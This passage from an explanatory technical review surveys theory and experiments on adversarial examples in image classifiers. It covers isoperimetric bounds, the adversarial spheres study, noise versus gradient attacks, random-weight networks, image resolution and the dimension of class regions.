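| 1% | 2.33 | 10.4% | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 13.8% | 5.6% | 0.8% |
| 1 in a million | 4.75 | 21.3% | 8.6% | 1.2% |
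| 1 in a billion | 6.00 | 26.8% | 10.8% | 1.5% |

Here the perturbation budget varies, and the threshold depends only on the error rate, not on a spurious-to-signal ratio as in the linear model. If the error rate is fixed and the budget is a fixed fraction of the input's length, the share of vulnerable inputs tends to 1 as the dimension d grows, however small the fraction. In that limit, the share jumps at a relative budget of zero, so the rise is a phase transition.

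The theorem concerns inputs on which the model is wrong, so it has no consequences for a perfect classifier. It gives only an upper limit on how far away the errors can be. How much closer they are than this limit depends on what the model has learned.

### Classifying two spheres

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (or *Adversarial Spheres*; Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) compared trained networks with a bound of this kind. Each input is a random point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the task is to tell which sphere it came from. A classifier that checks whether the input's length exceeds 1.15 never makes a mistake.

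The attacker in this experiment can only move an input along the sphere it lies on, so the true label stays the same and the attacked input could still have been drawn from the data. The experiment tests the common view that adversarial examples exist only because attacks leave the region where real data occur.

In d dimensions, a single coordinate of a random point on the sphere of radius 1 is nearly Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√d. The noise unit is therefore 1/√d, and the average ℓ2 distance to the nearest error is at most about

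Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√d,

where μ is the error rate on that sphere. The worst case for the attacker is a set of errors that forms a cap, the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut. With 0.1% error in 500 dimensions, the bound is 3.09/22.4, or about 0.14. Two random points on the same sphere are typically 1.41 apart, about ten times as far.

Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks, four for each combination of three architectures and five training set sizes, each from a different random start. One architecture squared its hidden values, and the other two were ReLU networks, the larger with eight layers and 29 million parameters. They measured error rates and distances at several points during training. In every architecture, the average distance from an input to the nearest error was close to the maximum the bound allows. On these data, then, a network with a measurable error rate is vulnerable mainly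 because it makes errors, and the location of those errors matters little.

The comparison leaves out networks whose error rates were too low to measure. One ReLU network, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million test points, half from each sphere. An attack still found errors on the inner sphere, at an average distance of 0.18. With no errors in 10 million test points from the inner sphere, the error rate there is unlikely to exceed 3 in 10 million, and at that rate the bound would allow a distance of about 0.22. This network's errors were therefore somewhat closer than the geometry requires.

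The squaring network shows where such errors can come from. After a rotation of the input, it compares

Σ αᵢzᵢ²

with 1, where zᵢ is a coordinate of the rotated input and αᵢ is a learned coefficient. The signal feature is the squared length, Σ zᵢ², so the spurious component is whatever makes the coefficients unequal. The network is perfect if every αᵢ lies between 0.59 and 1.

With 50 million training points, the network reached such a solution and had no adversarial examples. With one million, at least 325 of the 500 coefficients fell outside the range, but the network still made no errors on 20 million test points. A random input spreads its length over all 500 coordinates, so the coefficients that are too high offset those that are too low. An attacker can shift the length of an inner-sphere input into coordinates whose coefficients are too high, which pushes the sum above 1.

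Gilmer and colleagues also started the squaring network with perfect coefficients and continued training it on the million points. The average loss on test data went down, but the worst-case loss went up, and the attack found errors after 1,000 steps. As in the models of gradient descent described earlier, a robust solution was available, but training moved away from it.

### Large random noise against small attacks

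As the √d gap between chosen and random perturbations suggests, random noise rarely finds such nearby errors. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, calculated how rarely. Suppose an input lies at ℓ2 distance r from a flat decision boundary, and someone adds a random perturbation drawn uniformly from a ball of radius R, where R is at least r. The perturbation crosses the boundary with probability at most

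½(1 − r²/R²)^(d/2).

In 3,072 dimensions, random noise drawn from a ball whose radius is five times the size of the smallest attack crosses the decision boundary less than once in 10²⁷ attempts. If the radius is ten times the size of that attack, the noise crosses at most once in 10 million attempts.

Sutton and colleagues built this into a model with two classes, each spread over a ball of radius 1. The centres are 2r apart, and the classifier cuts halfway between them. Take r = 0.05, 10,000 dimensions and uniformly distributed inputs. Their bounds then give the following:

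- The classifier is wrong on at most about 2 inputs in a million.
- A perturbation of length 0.1 can change its prediction on all but about 2 in a million.
- Random noise from a ball of radius 0.5 leads to a wrong prediction at most 0.4% of the time.

They proved more general versions for curved boundaries and other distributions. In the two-ball model, they also showed that a perturbation that pushes one input clearly past the boundary will very probably do the same to another input of the same class.

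However, the attacks in the two-ball model do not clearly cause errors. The attacker moves inputs along the signal direction, as with the linear classifier that has no spurious component, and a perturbation of 0.1 moves a typical input of one class to where inputs of the other class typically lie. The theorem explains why noise tests miss a nearby boundary, whether or not the boundary is in the right place.

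The experiments avoid this problem because a small change to a photograph normally preserves its label. For three datasets, Sutton and colleagues trained a separate network for each pair of classes, and for ImageNet they used two existing networks. For each image that a gradient attack could change, they drew 2,000 random perturbations from a ball whose radius was a multiple of the attack's ℓ2 length. These are the results on test images, with medians over a set of class pairs for the first three rows:

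| Dataset and network | Accuracy | Images with an attack | Of those, changed by noise up to 2 times as long | Up to 5 times | Up to 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.8% | 90.0% | 0.2% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 99.4% | 53.0% | 0.1% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 98.5% | 77.0% | 0.4% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 70.8% | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 66.5% | 97.1% | – | – | 1.4% |

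An image counts as changed by noise if any of the 2,000 draws succeeded, so a single draw is much less effective than these numbers suggest.

Noise was more effective than the flat-boundary formula predicts. For CIFAR-10 and noise ten times as long as the attack, the formula gives at most a 0.02% chance that any of 2,000 draws changes an image's classification, but the classification changed for 40.6% of images. Either the boundaries curve around the images or the gradient attack missed shorter perturbations. In 3,072 dimensions, perturbations a little over a third shorter than those the attack found would account for the difference. The comparison therefore confirms that noise is less effective than attacks, but it doesn't confirm the formula.

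Sutton and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks on images with large random noise added. This reduced accuracy substantially but did not make the networks much less susceptible to attacks. The researchers warn that checking robustness by sampling noise may require exponentially more samples as the dimension grows. An exception is a classifier whose decision boundary gets closer and closer to typical inputs, with the distance shrinking towards zero as the dimension grows. In their example of such a classifier, random noise keeps a fixed chance of crossing the boundary, so a noise test would reveal the problem.

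### Networks that have learned nothing

A network's output can be just as sensitive before training. Montanari and Wu (2023), in *Adversarial examples in random neural networks with general activations*, studied fully connected networks with independent Gaussian weights, as at the start of ordinary training. They fixed an input of ℓ2 length √d and asked how far it must move along the gradient to flip the sign of the output.

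Montanari and Wu proved that, for two-layer networks, a step whose length grows arbitrarily slowly with d is enough to cause a flip. As d and the network's width go to infinity, the probability of a flip tends to 1, while the ratio of the step's length to the input's length tends to 0. Earlier theorems had required the width to stay below some limit, so it was still possible that extremely wide networks were more robust. Montanari and Wu removed that limit and allowed almost any common activation function. They also extended the analysis to deeper networks.

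In a rough calculation for a wide two-layer ReLU network with weights drawn as in the theorem, the output at the fixed input is Gaussian with a standard deviation of about 0.71, and its gradient has a length of about 0.71. The distance to the nearest point where the output is zero is therefore distributed like the absolute value of a standard normal variable. The output changes sign within a distance of 0.67 for half of such networks and within 2 for 95%. In 3,072 dimensions, these distances are 1.2% and 3.5% of the input's length.

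If an image's pixel values have a root mean square of about 0.5, the median step is about 0.34. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network of Ilyas and colleagues had only 4.5% robust accuracy at a smaller ℓ2 budget of 0.25. By this crude comparison, ordinary training apparently leaves a network at least as fragile as a simple network with random weights.

Convolutional networks, which apply the same weights across an image, are harder to analyse, but Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved a similar theorem for them in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*. For any fixed input with values between −1 and 1, a single gradient step of constant ℓ2 length flips the output's sign with probability at least 95%. If most of the input's values are not close to zero, that step is 1/√d of the input's length, up to a constant factor. Even a linear function with random weights needs a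 step of this order, so we shouldn't expect a much smaller perturbation to work.

Their proof has three parts. With high probability, the output is at most some constant a in size, and the gradient has a length of at least another constant C. Within a distance of 2a/C from the input, the gradient changes by at most C/3. Following the gradient over that distance therefore moves the output by at least

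(2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3,

which is more than enough to reverse its sign. Proving that one straight step also works takes a little more care.

The theorem assumes that the number of layers is constant and that layers do not widen too much from one to the next. The activation function must be smooth, which rules out ReLU but allows smooth versions of it. Daniely and Mehalel expect similar methods to work for ReLU. An earlier result on convolutional networks needed no limit on width, but its perturbations were larger and it did not provide a way to find them.

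These theorems are about changed predictions rather than errors, because a network with random weights has not learned any labels. Practically all the weight in such a network is spurious, even though the network has not learned fragile patterns, memorised noise or mixed features together. A trained network's strong reaction to a small perturbation therefore does not by itself show that one of those processes caused it.

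But random weights alone can't explain adversarial examples in trained networks, and neither can leftover starting weights, because attacks on one trained network often transfer to others. Adversarial training can also remove much of the initial sensitivity.

Montanari and Wu point out that isoperimetry explains why almost every input has an adversarial example nearby, but not why these examples are easy to find. Their theorem, like Daniely and Mehalel's, shows that one step along the gradient is enough to find one, at least before the network is trained.

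### Real images are not spread like a Gaussian

One objection to the isoperimetric argument is that real images don't fill their space evenly. Gilmer and colleagues showed how much this matters on MNIST, where digits vary a great deal along a few directions and hardly at all along many others. A half-space that cuts off 1% of the digits along the direction of greatest variation lies at an average ℓ2 distance of about 6.6 from a digit. A network that made its errors there would be far more robust than real ones. An ordinary convolutional network had a similar error rate, 0.7%, but the average distance from a digit to the nearest error was only 1.3.

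The geometry of the MNIST data therefore permits much more robustness than ordinary training achieves. Another half-space, placed along a direction of low variation, contained only 0.01% of the digits but lay at an average distance of 0.084. Because the data vary much more in some directions than in others, robustness depends heavily on which directions a network uses, so explanations based on spurious weight remain possible.

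*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* examines the objection for larger images. It considers a theorem by Shafahi and colleagues for inputs in a cube with sides of length 1. Suppose that a classifier assigns less than half of the cube's volume to a class, and that the density of the class never exceeds U. Then the share of its inputs that the classifier gets wrong, or that an ℓ2 perturbation of length ε can move out of the class, is at least

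1 − U·e^(−πε²)/(2πε).

The bound approaches 1 as the dimension d grows if ε grows like √d and U stays bounded. But if a class occupies only a tiny part of the cube, its density there must be very high, and the bound can fall below zero.

To see which case applies, the experimenters enclosed the images of each class in a box aligned with the class's principal directions and calculated the box's volume, e^(−λd). For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at a resolution of 32 × 32 to 2.91 at 96 × 96, so the typical side of the box shrank from about 0.45 to 0.05. At λ = 0.80, the theorem guarantees nothing until the mean squared change per pixel value reaches about 0.25. In the study's attacks, a change of less than 0.001 made every network misclassify 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

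The box volumes are rough estimates. Each box was fitted to at least 30,000 images per class, but for the seeds these were altered copies of only 300 originals. At 96 × 96, an image has 27,648 dimensions, nearly as many as there were images, and a box fitted to so few points comes out thin in many directions even if the true distribution isn't. Some of the rise in λ may therefore come from the small sample. The values at 32 × 32 are less affected, and they already make the theorem uninformative.

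According to a theorem by Pal and colleagues that the study cites, a robust classifier requires tightly packed classes, but tight packing is not sufficient because the classes must also be far enough apart. Geometry therefore does not determine whether high-resolution images must be vulnerable.

### Changing only the image resolution

The same study includes experiments on high-resolution images reduced to four sizes, from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400, so that the number of dimensions varied 39-fold while the content stayed the same. The three datasets were 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes, and 17,411 artificial images, each to be matched to one of 10 image generators. For each dataset and size, the experimenters trained four kinds of network in four ways (normally, with adversarial training, and with two methods that clean the image first), for a total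 of 192 networks.

Their attack took small gradient steps until the prediction changed. For each network, they recorded the mean squared change per pixel value that sufficed for 90% of correctly classified images. The table gives this number for the most robust network at each size, along with the corresponding ℓ2 length, which is the square root of the mean squared change times the number of pixel values:

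| Dataset | Mean squared change, 64 × 64 | Mean squared change, 400 × 400 | Reduction | ℓ2 length, 64 × 64 | ℓ2 length, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 0.00067 | 0.000043 | 15-fold | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Dishes | 0.00032 | 0.000057 | 6-fold | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| Image generators | 0.000071 | 0.0000033 | 22-fold | 0.9 | 1.3 |

Whether attacks became easier depends on the measure. The change to each pixel became less noticeable, but the perturbation's total ℓ2 length increased. The image's ℓ2 length grew about sixfold, so the perturbation became 2.4 to 4.7 times shorter relative to the image.

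Isoperimetry with a fixed amount of noise per pixel, like the theorems on random weights, implies a roughly constant ℓ2 length and therefore a 39-fold fall in the mean squared change. If an attacker could only enlarge a low-resolution perturbation along with the image, the mean squared change would not fall at all. The measured reductions lie between these two predictions. One might expect this of photographs, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so each extra pixel adds less than one independent dimension on average.

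Networks built on the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, provide a partial control because the encoder resizes every picture to 224 × 224 before processing it. On the photographs of dishes, the mean squared change that fooled the undefended version still fell about 6.5-fold between the smallest and largest image sizes, and a larger first layer can't explain that fall. However, enlarged low-resolution pictures are blurry, and the experimenters trained a new classifier on top of the encoder for each size, so the number of pixels was not the only difference.

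Targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong class, follow a similar pattern. Under Gaussian isoperimetry, if a model assigns 10% of all inputs to some class, at least 99% of inputs lie within 1.28 + 2.33 = 3.6 noise units of that class's region. The study includes a related theorem for the cube, in which the extra change needed to reach a chosen class becomes negligible as the dimension grows. In the experiments on the seed photographs, the mean squared change for a targeted attack was 3.8 times that for an untargeted one at the smallest size and 2.3 times at the largest. For the dishes, the ratio fell from 3.6 to 2.6, but for the image generators it fell from 3.5 to 2.3 and then rose to 3.9.

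### How many dimensions a class region fills

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, attribute adversarial examples to the set of inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class, which they call the network's perceptual manifold for that class. Training can change this set, whereas the ambient dimension of an image is fixed. If the manifold fills most of image space, every image must lie close to it.

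They define the set as all images to which the network gives the class a probability above 90%. To sample it, they start from an image of random noise and follow the gradient that raises the probability until it passes 90%. They then measure how many dimensions a million such samples occupy. Their main measure is the participation ratio,

(Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ²,

where the λᵢ are the variances of the samples along their principal directions. If the samples vary equally along k directions and not at all along the others, the ratio is k. A second measure estimates dimension from the distances between each sample and its two nearest neighbours, and gives only a lower limit for sets of high dimension.

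For an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network with 94.8% standard accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for the real photographs of a class. The second measure gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. On ImageNet, the participation ratio was over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and about 20 for the photographs. CLIP gave similar results, even for a text prompt made of random letters.

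Salvatore and colleagues call this gap exponential misalignment because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. By their account, there are exponentially many images that a network confidently classifies as cats but no person would.

They predicted that more robust networks would have class regions of lower dimension, and tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from a public ranking. They reported a clear negative correlation between dimension and robust accuracy, without giving a coefficient, and a similar trend on ImageNet. The most robust CIFAR-10 networks had a participation ratio of about 250. Samples from most regions looked like noise, but one of the more robust networks, with 71% robust accuracy, produced some recognisable samples for horse, dog and deer. The participation ratios for those classes were between 80 and 140.

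The distance to the region also changed as predicted. The squared ℓ2 distance from a random image to the region was close to zero for the highest-dimensional regions and about 600 for the lowest-dimensional ones. For comparison, two random images have a squared distance of about 512. Starting from photographs instead of noise gave slightly shorter distances.

The sampling method makes the high measured dimensions harder to interpret. By a standard formula, a million images of pure noise would have a measured participation ratio of about 3,063 in 3,072 dimensions and about 131,000 in 150,528 dimensions. The values for the ordinary CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks are almost exactly the same. Their samples evidently stayed close to the noise they started from, because the networks needed only a tiny change to reach 90% confidence. A high dimension measured this way may therefore reflect the short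 distance to the region rather than explain it.

In the strict mathematical sense, the region has the full 3,072 dimensions for every network whose output varies continuously, robust or not, because if an image gets a probability above 90%, so does every image close enough to it. The set of images that a person would call a cat also has the full 3,072 dimensions, since a person would still see a cat after a faint change to any pixel. The figure of about 10 describes photographs of cats, which are only some of the images that people would accept as cats, so the comparison with human concepts is between two different kinds of set.

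Measuring regions by volume avoids this difficulty. By isoperimetry, a region in a cube with sides of length 1 has volume at most e^(−πr²) if at least half the cube's points are a distance r or more from it. For an average image to be 20 away from a network's cat region, that region would have to occupy less than 10⁻⁵⁴⁵ of image space. This agrees with the idea behind the study, since a robust network must reject nearly all of image space, whatever dimension we assign to the rest. But the measured distances don't prove that the regions are this small, because the gradient search may miss a closer point.

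Across the 18 existing networks, lower measured dimension is correlated with greater robustness, but the correlation can't show which causes the other. Adversarial training could make networks robust in some other way and lower the measured dimension as a by-product, since samples have to move further from their starting noise when small changes no longer have much effect on the network's output.

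The 90% cut-off may add to the trend. Robust networks typically classify test images correctly with only 60–70% confidence, while ordinary networks often do so with 95% or more. The cut-off therefore selects typical images for ordinary networks, but for robust networks it selects only images classified with unusually high confidence.

The correlation also does not establish that low dimension is required for robustness, although the study's title claims it is. One of the 18 networks had 43% robust accuracy even though the participation ratios of its class regions ranged from about 1,400 to 3,000. A network can evidently be considerably robust without class regions whose dimension is close to that of real photographs, but it remains unclear whether it can be almost perfectly robust without them. None of the 18 networks had a training objective that directly targeted the dimension. A stronger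 test would lower the dimension by some means other than adversarial training and then measure whether robust accuracy rises.
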